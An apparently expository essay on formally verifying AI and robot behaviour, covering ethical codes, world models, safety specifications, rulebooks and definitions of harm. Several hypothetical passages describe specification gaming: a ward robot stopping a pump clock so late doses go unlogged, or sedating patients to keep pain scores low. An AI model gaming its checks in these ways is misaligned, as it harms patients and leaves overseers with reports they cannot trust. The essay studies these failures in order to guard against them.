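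One proposed safeguard is to have the people affected approve the rules. Dennis and Fisher argue that this is not enough, using the example of a smart home they helped to program. A fire breaks out at night, and people can get out only if the lights are on. The designers gave the lights a value of −1, for the electricity they use, and people's safety a value of 10. The program followed the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. Because having the lights on counted as a bad effect and was the means of escape, the program did not evacuate the house.

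The rules had looked straightforward, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved them. They recommend checking that the program follows its ethical theory correctly and also checking specific scenarios, for example that it always evacuates the house in a fire.

A plan may not have its expected effect even when the robot has true beliefs about the present and a good ranking. The left turn in the intruder case was the best plan available, and it failed. Similarly, Fisher, Dennis and Webster could not prove that a satellite would always stay on its path, because gas from a broken fuel line might push it off. They could prove that if the satellite believes it has left the path, it will eventually form an intention to return. Their failed attempts to prove more also revealed bugs, including one that could make the satellite try to move to two places at once.

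Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend the weaker guarantee by comparing the agent to a human pilot. Aircraft certification usually assumes that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe. Engineers can verify this about the agent, but not about a person. They also think the public will care whether a robot caused a danger knowingly or by accident. But the accuracy of the agent's beliefs matters just as much to a person on the runway. Their method does not check that accuracy, which Fisher, Dennis and Webster treat as a separate analysis.

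### Why the program could be checked

The formula in the intruder case refers to untried plans and the principles they violate. The model checker can evaluate it because the agent's reasons are explicit in its program. Dennis and colleagues made these reasons visible to the checker by having the agent record as beliefs which plans were applicable, which it had tried and which principles each plan would violate. They considered this undesirable because extra beliefs can affect how a program runs. But the agent was already using this information to choose its plans, so they did not have to reconstruct its reasons from its behaviour.

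The agent's discrete inputs also make checking easier. The control system usually reports only whether a value has crossed some threshold, rather than the exact sensor reading, so the model checker has a finite number of combinations to go through.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster contrast such agents with neural networks, whose reasons for acting are often "quite opaque". *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends leaving a system's executive decisions to symbolic components, such as BDI agents, so engineers can verify them. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) makes the same choice and notes that checking the agent's code offline does not slow it down in operation.

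Dennis and Fisher think a system could still learn its users' values over time under this approach, provided it stores them as explicit rules or rankings. It could then check itself against standard scenarios after each change and alert someone if its users' preferences seemed to conflict with ordinary ethics.

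## What counts as a guaranteed-safe AI system

Dennis and colleagues checked their aircraft agent without modelling the outside world, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model whose assumptions are stated openly so that other people can dispute them. Their definition of GS AI requires "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" that rest on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together. The verifier must provide "an auditable proof certificate" that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

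Most of the systems described so far lack at least one of the three components. The months of testing before ChatGPT's release involved no world model or formal specification, so they could not have produced this kind of guarantee. The aircraft agent has a formal property and a model checker, but the property covers only the agent's beliefs. The 2006 hospital robots come closer because the formulas that link their actions to graded outcomes amount to a tiny world model. But the 2006 proof covers any robots that obey the code, whereas a GS AI guarantee has to cover the particular robots on the ward.

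The repaired drip would qualify, even though its world model leaves out the real pump's delay in stopping, because the definition sets no minimum for the model's accuracy. Dalrymple and colleagues grade the quality of each of the three components separately, on its own scale.

### The formal version

An appendix to the 2024 paper restates the definition as a tuple, or ordered list, of four items. The fourth is the policy that the guarantee is about.

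| Item | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The observations and actions so far, with the latest observation | A probability distribution over the next action |
| World model | The way the system behaves | One or more probability distributions over what then happens |
| Specification | What happens | Whether it is acceptable |
| Verifier | The policy, the world model and the specification | The guarantee |

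The world model may return a credal set (a set of probability distributions) because the evidence often doesn't single out one distribution. Suppose a new infusion pump has run for 1,000 hours without jamming. That record is unsurprising if such pumps jam once in 2,000 hours, and also if they jam once in a million hours. A designer who had to enter a single figure would be making up information. With a credal set, the designer can enter the whole range, and the verifier has to cope with all of it. If C is the credal set and δ is the highest probability of a violation that the overseers will accept, the guarantee is

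P(violation) ≤ δ for every P in C.

Whether a system counts as guaranteed safe therefore depends on the least favourable distribution in C. This protects against overly optimistic estimates, but a designer who can rule out very few distributions gets no guarantee. If C contains every possible distribution, for example, one of them makes a violation certain.

An AI system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier can establish the inequality, regardless of how the AI was built. The tuple doesn't record the method, so the hand-written drip rule and the neural network that imitates nurses are equally eligible. The definition also gives no weight to how carefully a system was trained.

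### Proofs, bounds and estimates

The 2024 paper allows several standards for a "proof certificate". The strongest is a proof that the system satisfies the specification for every input it could receive. Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, describes this kind of verification in *Trustworthy AI* (2020). Engineers either prove a property "once and for all over a large domain" or find a counterexample, such as an input for which the program gives the wrong output. The model checker's result for the repaired drip is a proof of this kind.

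In a ward where pumps jam and sensors drift, a violation will probably happen at some point, so nobody can prove from a realistic world model that none ever will. The verifier can instead compute an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The bound is sound if the probability according to the world model never exceeds it. An upper bound of 1 is always sound, so the difficulty is finding a sound bound that is low enough to be useful.

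The weakest guarantee that the paper allows is an estimate that converges on the right answer as the verifier does more computation. Simulation is a familiar way to produce one. Suppose the limit is one violation in a million nights and, according to the world model, the system's true rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times too high. A simulation of 10,000 nights will still show no violations more than a third of the time. It takes about three million simulated nights without a violation to support a rate below one in a million with 95% confidence. Knowing that the estimate converges therefore isn't enough to determine how wrong it is when the simulation stops.

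A guarantee can also hold only after the system has seen enough data. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe the 2024 framework's guarantees as sometimes probabilistic and only asymptotic, and their own results are of this type. They prove that a bound on the probability of harm is correct once the system has made enough observations. Their basic theorem doesn't give the number needed, though they note that further assumptions would give a rate of convergence.

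### Seven proposals under one definition

Dalrymple and colleagues count seven agendas as central examples. All seven predate the definition, and they differ on much of what it does not specify.

Wing and Berkeley's Sanjit Seshia start from established engineering practice. Wing points out that Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon already use formal verification on hardware and software, and she wants to extend it to AI. Seshia's proposal covers whole systems that contain a learned part, such as a car that uses a neural network to recognise obstacles. It requires formal models of both the car and its surroundings.

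Two other proposals bear mainly on the specification. *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (Szegedy, 2020) argues for building AI that learns to translate ordinary language into statements a machine can verify. Szegedy was interested in general reasoning across mathematics and computer science, but specifying safe behaviour requires the same translation. Russell doubts that anyone can write down human goals completely, so he proposes a machine that treats people's preferences as unknown and learns about them from what people do.

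Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, rely on proof more heavily than any of the others. They want powerful hardware to run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it will satisfy a given specification. George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in a 1998 thesis, for much simpler properties. In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI systems would discover algorithms and write the code and proofs, while people, with AI assistance, would keep control of the specification. They also make what they call a controversial claim, that the deployed code will generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Instead, an AI would write ordinary code directly, or other AI tools would extract the algorithm a network had learned and rewrite it as code.

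Tegmark and Omohundro, like Bringsjord in his slides, call proof "the only hope". They mean the only hope for a guaranteed way to control an AI more capable than people. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. This is true if the proof describes the hardware accurately, as it might for a lock or a chip. But they also say that people can precisely model the behaviour of social systems, which is much harder to believe. One of their examples is a DNA-synthesis machine that makes only what has been proved safe for humans. Such a proof would need a formal account of what a new virus does to a human body and to a population. They suggest starting with easier specifications, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

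In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio says that confidently wrong predictions of harm would be unacceptable from a superintelligent AI. He therefore wants a world model that represents uncertainty by keeping many theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that the system favours simple theories that fit the data and weights each one by its posterior probability (how plausible the theory is given the evidence).

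Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the one who is right may be outvoted. Adopting the most pessimistic member's estimate of harm is safe, because it can't be lower than the correct member's, but a single member with an implausible theory could then block every action. Bengio and colleagues propose a compromise that takes plausibility into account. The system multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm that the theory predicts. It then picks the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's predicted probability of harm as the bound. If the bound is too high, the system rejects the action.

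This verifier checks one action at a time while the AI is running. Tegmark and Omohundro also allow real-time checks, but theirs would check a proof rather than an estimate. Instead of requiring a developer to write a formal safety constraint, Bengio and colleagues represent harm as a yes-or-no variable whose meaning can depend on the theory. The developer does need a source of data about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. The system must also give the true theory a prior probability above zero. Otherwise, it will still settle on the theories that best fit its observations, but these may be wrong about a harm it has never observed.

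In the most recent paper in this line, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) warn that training a system on the results of its outputs could give it goals that no designer specified. A predictor with such goals might bias its estimates of harm. They give a formal safety argument for a predictor trained only to approximate the posterior, from statements labelled with their epistemic context.

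Dalrymple's agenda is closer to Tegmark and Omohundro's in its use of proof and to Bengio's in its treatment of uncertainty. His world model is an explicit mathematical object that people can inspect, although they don't have to build it by hand. It has to predict well only the variables that matter to the specification, for the range of outputs the AI might produce, so it can be a weaker predictor than the AI it constrains. He represents uncertainty as a credal set with no weights on its members, which can change the verdict on the same evidence.

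### The intensive-care ward with numbers

The 2006 hospital case can serve as an example, with invented numbers. The two robots' software counts as a single policy that makes one decision a minute for a twelve-hour night, or 720 decisions. The specification rules out any night on which H1's life support ends without human authorisation or H2's pain medication is more than 15 minutes late. The overseers accept a violation probability of one in a million per night. The world model covers the patients, the pumps, the sensors and the staff. Because the pumps are new, it gives only a range for the risk that a decision leads to a violation, from one in a billion (10⁻⁹) to one in a hundred million (10⁻⁸).

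The verifier can turn a bound for one decision into a bound for a whole night by multiplying it by 720, the number of decisions in the night. This follows from the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent.

| | Most favourable distribution | Least favourable distribution |
|---|---|---|
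| Risk per decision | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Bound for the night | 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

The guarantee has to hold for every distribution in the credal set, so the system as a whole fails to meet it. The robots may still be safe, because the union bound can greatly overestimate the risk. If all the violations came from a single fault that affects either every decision that night or none, the risk for the night could be as low as the risk for one decision. But if the decisions fail independently, the bound is almost exact, and at the upper end of the range the risk is about seven times the limit.

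To pass, the risk per decision has to be below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ in every distribution. A designer might rule out the higher risk estimates by testing the pumps for longer, or lower them by using a better pump. Alternatively, the robots could make only 100 decisions a night, for which the bound is exactly one in a million, and leave the rest to nurses. But if a nurse is slow to respond, H2's medication will be late, which is also a violation. The world model would have to include the nurses' response times to show whether handing over the decisions had helped. The 2006 method had no way to count the harm such a delay might cause the patient.

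Weighting the possibilities, as Bengio proposes, gives a different answer. Suppose the low figure is 95% likely given the evidence and the high figure is 5% likely. Multiplying each figure by its probability gives 0.95 × 7.2 × 10⁻⁷, or about 6.8 × 10⁻⁷, for the low figure and 0.05 × 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, or 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, for the high one. The low figure has the larger product, so the system uses it and the robots pass. They would fail if the high figure were more than about 9% likely. The weighted average of the two bounds is 1.04 × 10⁻⁶, just over the limit, so the cautious rule is more lenient here than averaging. The theorem allows this because its bound is guaranteed to be correct only after enough observations, and a 5% chance of the worse theory may mean that there haven't been enough yet. A hospital that used this rule in its first week would be relying on a guarantee that did not yet apply.

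### What the 2006 verdict lacked

The 2006 verdict on each ethical code was yes or no, whereas the 2024 definition uses a probability of violation, and the overseers have to decide how high a probability to accept. If they set the limit at one in a million per ward per night, a thousand wards running at exactly that limit would have a violation about once every two years and nine months on average. The overseers may also want a separate limit for each kind of violation, since the specification above treats a late painkiller and an unauthorised death as equally bad.

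The robots' obedience is now part of what the verifier has to establish. In 2006 it was a premise, which a jammed pump would have contradicted. In the new version, a possible jam adds to the probability of a violation. So does a software bug that makes R1 switch off the ventilator, provided the verifier works from R1's actual policy. The assumptions are now in the world model. If it leaves out a way for the pump to jam, the bound will be too low, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the error.

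A specification of this kind also covers what happens to the patients, whereas O\* prescribed what the robots should do. If a power cut makes the medication late, the night counts as a violation even if R2 did everything correctly, which seems right from H2's point of view. It is more troubling that a night could satisfy a specification that mentioned only H1's survival even if R1 ended life support without authorisation, provided a nurse restored it within seconds and H1 was unharmed. Under Horty's logic, R1 would get no credit for H1's survival, because R1's own choice did not guarantee it. Overseers who also care about how the robot behaves have to write the forbidden act into the specification, as the one above does for life support.

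Judging outcomes also requires a way to recognise them. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent may find rare states in which harm occurs but is recorded as not having occurred. On the ward, R2 might find that switching off the medication pump's clock prevents any dose from being logged as late.

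## Specifications: writing down what is acceptable

Stopping the pump's clock might satisfy the ward's specification as written, but it isn't what the overseers wanted. Both programmes depend on a match between what people write and what they want. They share an argument with three premises:

1. People can state formally, before the system acts, which behaviour is acceptable.
2. The formal statement captures what they meant.
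3. A system that satisfies the statement is good enough to use.

If all three are true, a proof that the system satisfies the statement is sufficient reason to let it act.

Brundage disputed this kind of argument in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014), ten years before anyone used the term GS AI. He concluded that building ethical constraints into intelligent systems cannot guarantee that they behave ethically. He also thought that solving the technical problem would not be enough to secure good social outcomes.

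### What a specification can contain

The two conditions in the 2006 paper cover duties as well as prohibitions. A "safety specification" can also cover both, because Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" to mean the most important requirements on a system's behaviour. Their household robot, for example, has to clean rooms and fetch things as well as avoid hurting people. The term is narrower in traditional formal methods, where a safety property only rules things out.

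They define a specification as a function

ψ : Π × M → [0, 1],

where Π is the set of policies and M is the set of world models. It gives a number between 0 and 1 for each policy in each world model. One language they suggest for writing specifications is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which dates from 1994. With one step per minute, the ward's specification in PCTL is

P≤0.000001 [ F≤720 (unauthorised or late) ].

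F≤720 means "at some point in the next 720 steps", and the P in front limits the probability to one in a million. The words in brackets stand for the two kinds of violation, an unauthorised end to life support and a late dose. PCTL can also express a duty with a deadline. For example, P≥0.999999 [ F≤15 given ] requires a probability of at least 0.999999 that the patient gets a dose within 15 minutes.

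Unlike Horty's logic, the PCTL formula doesn't specify whose duty it is to give the dose, and it has no counterpart to permission. Under the 2006 method, a robot stops and asks before doing anything the overseers forgot to mention, whereas the PCTL formula lets the robots do anything, even turn off the ward's heating, as long as it doesn't make either of the two listed events too likely. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss conservative conditions that are stricter than safety requires, but a robot that gives people medication could hardly meet one of their examples, that an AI has no incentive to influence any part of the outside world.

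They exclude unbounded measures so that a system can satisfy its specification completely, which relieves the pressure to optimise further. R2 could never finish satisfying "Save the hospital as much money as possible", since it could always save a little more by withholding another dose, but it could fully satisfy "Spend no more than £500 a night". An upper limit of 1 on the scale is not enough by itself, because a system that maximised the probability of an on-time dose could keep adding spare pumps to gain another fraction of a per cent. The overseers' limit of one in a million solves this, because a system that meets it gains nothing from further precautions.

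### A scale from 0 to 7

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying safety by how much safety each would provide if implemented successfully. The levels below are theirs, but the examples are not.

| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A model that only learns to predict text |
| 1 | Human judges evaluate the system by intuition and preference | People rate a chatbot's answers |
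| 2 | Natural language, which a black-box AI interprets | A language model applies a written list of principles |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | The drip never runs without authorisation |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks linking some human concepts to physical states | A formula in which a network judges whether a patient is in pain |
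| 5 | Many parts that an AI writes and people audit | A long hospital code in which people have checked every clause |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties that take substantial effort to formalise | A general definition of harm |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts | None exists |

The ranking assumes that the specification at each level is correct, so a higher level is not always safer in practice. A correct rule about a drip (level 3) is safer to rely on than a flawed definition of harm (level 6).

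The 2024 paper also shows that some specifications are much harder to formalise than others. For a program that translates code from C to Rust, the specification is that the new code does what the old code did and lacks certain kinds of security flaw. For a medical agent, the specification includes "precise and effective treatment recommendations", and for a climate agent, it includes a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem. The paper states these last two specifications in English and does not formalise them.

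Specifying a whole system can be easier than specifying its parts, as Seshia has argued. For example, designers can require a car to keep clear of obstacles without defining what it means for its neural network to classify every picture of a pedestrian correctly.

Another option is to learn the specification from data about people's choices. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most such data, even in unlimited quantities, fit several different sets of preferences, and that the results depend heavily on assumptions about how behaviour reflects preferences. People also typically can't interpret what the system has learned. Many of the same difficulties apply to Russell's approach, which treats the problem as a game where a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows.

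### When someone has already broken a rule

A specification of ideal behaviour may give no guidance once someone has fallen short of it. Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate this with a paradox that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Let s mean that Jones, a surgeon, performs a lifesaving operation, and let t mean that he tells the patient he is going to. O again means "it ought to be that". The situation is:

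1. O(s). Jones ought to operate.
2. O(s → t). It ought to be that if Jones operates, he tells the patient he is going to.
3. ¬s → O(¬t). If Jones doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s. Jones doesn't operate.

Bringsjord and colleagues would bet that this has happened in some hospital. Yet in standard deontic logic it leads to a contradiction:

5. O(s) → O(t). From line 2, by the axiom that O(P → Q) implies O(P) → O(Q).
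6. O(t). From lines 1 and 5.
7. O(¬t). From lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬O(¬t). From line 6, by the axiom that a thing and its opposite are never both obligatory.

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. Intuitively, Jones should have told the patient as part of doing his job properly, and he should keep quiet now that he has failed. But standard deontic logic uses the same operator for both duties. A robot reasoning in this logic could use the contradiction to prove that any action was permitted, as it could after the pump jammed.

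Bringsjord and colleagues expected such cases to arise even if robots never failed, because the people working with the robots would sometimes fail. They knew of deontic logics that could handle these cases and were trying to adapt and mechanise those logics.

The PCTL formula for the ward is no more helpful after a failure, although it doesn't produce a contradiction. Once H2's medication is more than 15 minutes late, the formula counts the night as a violation, and it treats a 20-minute delay and a six-hour delay as equally bad.

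#### Ranked rulebooks

For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a rulebook, a specification that can distinguish small violations from large ones. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe using rulebooks for nuTonomy's cars. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a course of events violates it, with 0 for full compliance. A rule for a speed limit might measure how long the car spends above the limit. A rule against hitting people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still slows down as much as possible. The rulebook doesn't classify any course of events as inadmissible, because every option may be terrible and the car still has to choose one.

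Rules also have priorities. A course of events x is at least as good as a course y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-priority rule less than y does.

This removes the contradiction in Chisholm's case. Suppose the higher rule is that Jones operates, and the lower rule is that what he tells the patient matches what he does. A score of 1 means a violation.

| What Jones does | Operates (higher rule) | Words match deeds (lower rule) | Rank |
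|---|---|---|---|
| Operates and tells the patient | 0 | 0 | Best |
| Operates without telling the patient | 0 | 1 | Second |
| Neither operates nor tells the patient that he will | 1 | 0 | Third |
| Tells the patient that he will operate, but doesn't | 1 | 1 | Worst |

If Jones operates, it is better to tell the patient, and if he doesn't, it is better not to, though the score for the higher rule still shows that he failed the patient. There is no contradiction, because the rulebook only compares courses of events, without making any of them obligatory.

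The aircraft agent of Dennis and colleagues also ranked its principles, but it counted violations without measuring how serious they were. A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked. For example, if an obstacle blocks the lane, the designers may not care whether the car squeezes past it or crosses the lane marking, as long as it doesn't stay stuck. In both the agent and a rulebook, though, the slightest higher-ranked violation outweighs any amount of lower-ranked damage.

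The priorities can contain moral judgements that are easy to overlook. In one example from Censi and colleagues, a car must either hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. If avoiding collisions that are the car's fault takes priority over avoiding collisions that others cause, the car stays in its lane. In their experiment with an unavoidable collision, the planner chose a different path when avoiding at-fault collisions took priority than when the two kinds ranked equally. Ranking by fault may suit a manufacturer worried about liability, but it does not necessarily minimise injuries.

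Censi and colleagues prove that designers can refine a rulebook in three ways without reversing any existing strict preference: ranking two previously unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule at the bottom. The guarantee does not cover adding a rule higher up, so designers who discover late that they have left out something important may need to recheck earlier decisions.

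#### Backup systems

Dalrymple and colleagues combine the rulebook with a backup system. The car has to satisfy the full specification only in the scenarios its designers have specified, and monitors check whether the assumptions about those scenarios still hold. When they don't, a backup system takes over and maintains a smaller set of core safety requirements, since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

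The two mechanisms address different failures. The rulebook would help Jones choose the least bad option after failing to operate, whereas a backup system would be more like having another surgeon on call.

### A causal definition of harm

Many specifications would need to mention harm, which is hard to define. An appendix to the 2024 paper suggests starting from the definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), which Beckers, Chockler and Halpern developed with autonomous systems in mind.

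In this definition, each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, usually measured from the point of view of the person affected. There is also a default utility d, which represents what is normal or expected in the context. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- **H1.** The actual outcome has a utility below d.
- **H2.** There is an alternative action and a better outcome such that taking this action rather than the alternative caused the actual outcome rather than the better one.

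Suppose R2 delays H2's pain medication. The utility for H2 is 0.3, and it would have been 0.8 if the medication had arrived on time. The delay caused the worse outcome, so H2 (the condition, not the patient) holds. Whether H1 holds depends on the default:

| Default utility | Is 0.3 below the default? | Did the delay harm the patient? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.3 | No | No |

The robot, the medication and the patient's pain are the same in both rows, so the ethical judgement lies in the choice of default. Someone who supports the code J\*, which requires R2 to save money, could argue that patients in a poor hospital can't expect expensive medication on time, and set the default at 0.3. A supporter of O\* could reply that every patient is entitled to prompt pain relief, and set it at 0.6. Each could then have a valid proof about whether R2 harmed anyone.

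Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage. In one of their examples, a customer decides not to tip a waiter. This harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects a tip. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by performing euthanasia may also disagree about the default. The definition makes clear what they disagree about, but Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default.

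#### Which alternatives count

The verdict also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In another of their examples, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, officially needs 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence instead, injuring Bob. His injury has a utility of 0.5, compared with 0 for hitting the stationary car and 1 for no injury. If the default utility is 1, the car has harmed Bob.

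Beckers and colleagues call a harm strict only if the alternative would not have led to something worse. If the car's only alternative was to do nothing, the harm was not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified. But Bob says he would have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If the model includes alerting him as an option and he is right about his driving, the harm was strict. On the ward, a similar dispute could arise over whether R2 could have called a nurse.

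#### Disputes about causation

A simpler test would be whether the person would have been better off without the action. Beckers and colleagues reject this test because of cases like one from the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. He would have died anyway, but the heart attack still seems to have harmed him. Their definition of causation accounts for this harm by holding fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him when considering what would have happened without the heart attack. The appendix to the 2024 paper leaves out this step for simplicity, so the heart attack would not count as harm under its version.

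Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm using a default action instead of a default utility. Beckers and colleagues object that someone who takes the default action can then never do harm. For instance, if a doctor follows clinical guidelines in prescribing a medication and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is worse than the original illness, the definition implies that the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues object in turn that the rival definition classifies some intuitively harmless actions as harmful, and they give an example about a drowning soldier.

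Either definition would be hard to apply on a large scale. Beckers and colleagues note that deciding whether harm occurred is computationally intractable in general, though they expect the relevant models to be small enough for this not to matter. A world model of a hospital, however, might be too large. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition "just a starting point" and admit that implementing it in a complex world model would be a challenge.

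### Rules in plain English

Bringsjord and colleagues wanted formal codes partly because they thought machines could not work directly with natural language, and would not be able to "for the foreseeable future", so nobody could simply tell a robot to follow Asimov's laws.

This assumption no longer holds. Developers now train language models on constitutions, which are sets of principles written in ordinary language. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers using these principles, and the developers train it on the results.

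Dalrymple and colleagues include Constitutional AI on their scale. It fits their description of level 2, which is lower than a hand-written rule about a drip would rank. People may find the constitution clear, but a black-box model interprets it. Nobody can yet prove that the model interprets "harm" as its developers do, or that its behavior will follow that interpretation. The 2006 paper was wrong about what machines could do with English, but the reason it gave for a formal code, that people could then prove compliance, still applies.

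A constitution does have an advantage over a proof whose guarantee covers only the drip, because it can guide a model's response to a request that nobody foresaw.

For a chatbot, the formal alternative is also unclear. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that it never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the world, so a robust formal version would need a very detailed world model. A weaker requirement would be that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. Fisher, Dennis and Webster proved something similar about agents whose beliefs were explicit statements in a program, but there is no reliable way to determine the beliefs of a black-box model.

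### How often translations miss the meaning

The 2006 method relied on logicians to translate the ethical code into logic. Language models can now attempt this translation, called autoformalisation, which might make formal specifications much less work to write. But Amster and Baker (2026) point out in *claimcheck* that proving a program satisfies its specification does not establish that the specification captures what its author meant.

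*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) distinguishes two ways for a translation to go wrong. The resulting formula can be unsound, meaning that it allows behaviour the user does not intend, or incomplete, meaning that it rules out behaviour the user does intend. In one example, a program should return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the correct answer is 1, because the drop from 6 to 0 comes at position 1, counting from 0. One formula is unsound because it allows −1 as well as 1 for this list. Another is incomplete because it requires the answer to be the position of a drop, so it rejects the correct answer of −1 for lists that have none.

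On the ward, an unsound specification might let R2 withhold a dose that the overseers wanted H2 to have, and an incomplete one might stop R2 from giving that dose. No program can check a formula directly against the user's intention, because only the user knows that intention.

#### Error rates

Experts also make mistakes when formalising problems. *ReForm* (2025) reports errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written formal statements in miniF2F, which covers competition mathematics, and in 38.5% of those in ProofNet, which covers university mathematics. These errors occurred even though the problems have precise meanings and people had formalised them for other researchers to use.

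Studies of specifications for software and machines also find frequent errors:

- *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) tested how well a language-model system extracted requirements from informal descriptions of tasks such as transporting objects. It missed 28 of 71 requirements. It consistently captured the main sequence of operations but often left out strict logical constraints.
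- *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave three models a requirement together with code that failed to meet it. A faithful specification should expose the error. Only about a quarter of the models' attempts did so correctly. Even among specifications with valid syntax, the proportion was between a third and a half.
- *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) classifies defects in the specifications of 80 programming problems. In 48 of them, the defects came from pitfalls of the formal language Lean, such as missing brackets that changed the meaning. In 21, the specification misinterpreted the task.

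One of the Lean pitfalls is writing "and" where the author meant "if ... then". On the ward, "if a dose is due, R2 gives it" would become "a dose is due and R2 gives it", which R2 can't satisfy when no dose is due.

These rates come from different tasks, so they can't be combined into a general error rate, and code that is already wrong is a demanding test. But the omission of strict constraints is especially worrying for safety, because a proof could be flawless relative to a specification that describes the robot's normal work correctly but leaves out what it must never do. "Harm" is also less precise than a mathematical statement, so there is little reason to expect ethical requirements to be easier to translate.

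#### Checking the translation

Amster and Baker's tool has one model translate the formal specification back into English without access to the original requirement. A second model then judges whether the translation and the original requirement express the same guarantee. Overseers can read the translation, but the check relies on the second model's judgement.

Such judges are often right, but not reliably enough for a high-assurance guarantee. In the *ReForm* tests, the most accurate of seven models correctly judged whether a formal statement matched its informal version 85.8% of the time. The judge in *ProofPatch* (2026) was 84.5% accurate overall but did much worse on graduate-level mathematics, where it flagged 78 of 143 statements as unfaithful and only 40 of those flags were correct. Flags based on evidence that a proof checker had confirmed were more precise, with seven of eight correct,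 but they caught far fewer errors.

Logical tools are better at finding some structural faults. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses a solver to look for contradictions and for requirements that can never come into play. A solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all be true together. The method also has a model formalise the same requirement several times independently. If the versions keep differing in meaning, the English is probably ambiguous, and the solver can produce a case where they give different results. For "H2's medication must not be late", that might be a dose that leaves the pharmacy on time and reaches the patient 20 minutes later. The overseers can then decide what they meant. But if every version contains the same misreading, comparing them won't reveal it.

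### Proxies and optimisation

Even a specification that seems right can fail once a system starts trying to satisfy it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A proxy for harm may match people's judgements well in normal situations but diverge from them when a system optimises for it.

For example, the overseers might require H2's self-reported pain to stay below 4 out of 10. In ordinary care, a low score usually means the patient is comfortable. A robot looking for ways to keep the score low might discover that heavily sedated patients don't report pain.

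This problem barely arises for the robots of 2006, because each can only perform or refrain from one listed action. A system that can invent its own plans has many more ways to satisfy a specification's wording while defeating its purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate when the system is good at planning or optimisation. So the premise that satisfying the specification is enough is weakest for the powerful systems that concern them most.

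"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that the difficulty of writing specifications isn't unique to GS AI, since most approaches to AI safety need some formal account of what the system should optimise. It also predicts that AI will help by proposing and criticising specifications and by finding cases where two candidates give different results. This seems plausible, especially for finding such cases, although an AI that misunderstands "harm" may also miss the cases that matter.

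Brundage's point about social outcomes would hold even with a perfect specification, because a hospital could still buy robots that don't have to satisfy it. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly accept that solving the technical problem is not enough unless people adopt the solutions globally.

### Who decides what is acceptable

Bringsjord and colleagues left the choice of ethical code to human overseers. They did not discuss who should appoint the overseers or whether the patients should have a say.

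The 2024 definition requires the specification to encode "societal risk criteria", which should ideally come from collective deliberation. For instance, a society could limit the number of accidents of a given severity each year and require developers to show that their systems stay within those limits. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that formal specifications make democratic oversight easier because regulators and the public can examine and challenge them, which they can't do if developers use opaque or secret procedures.

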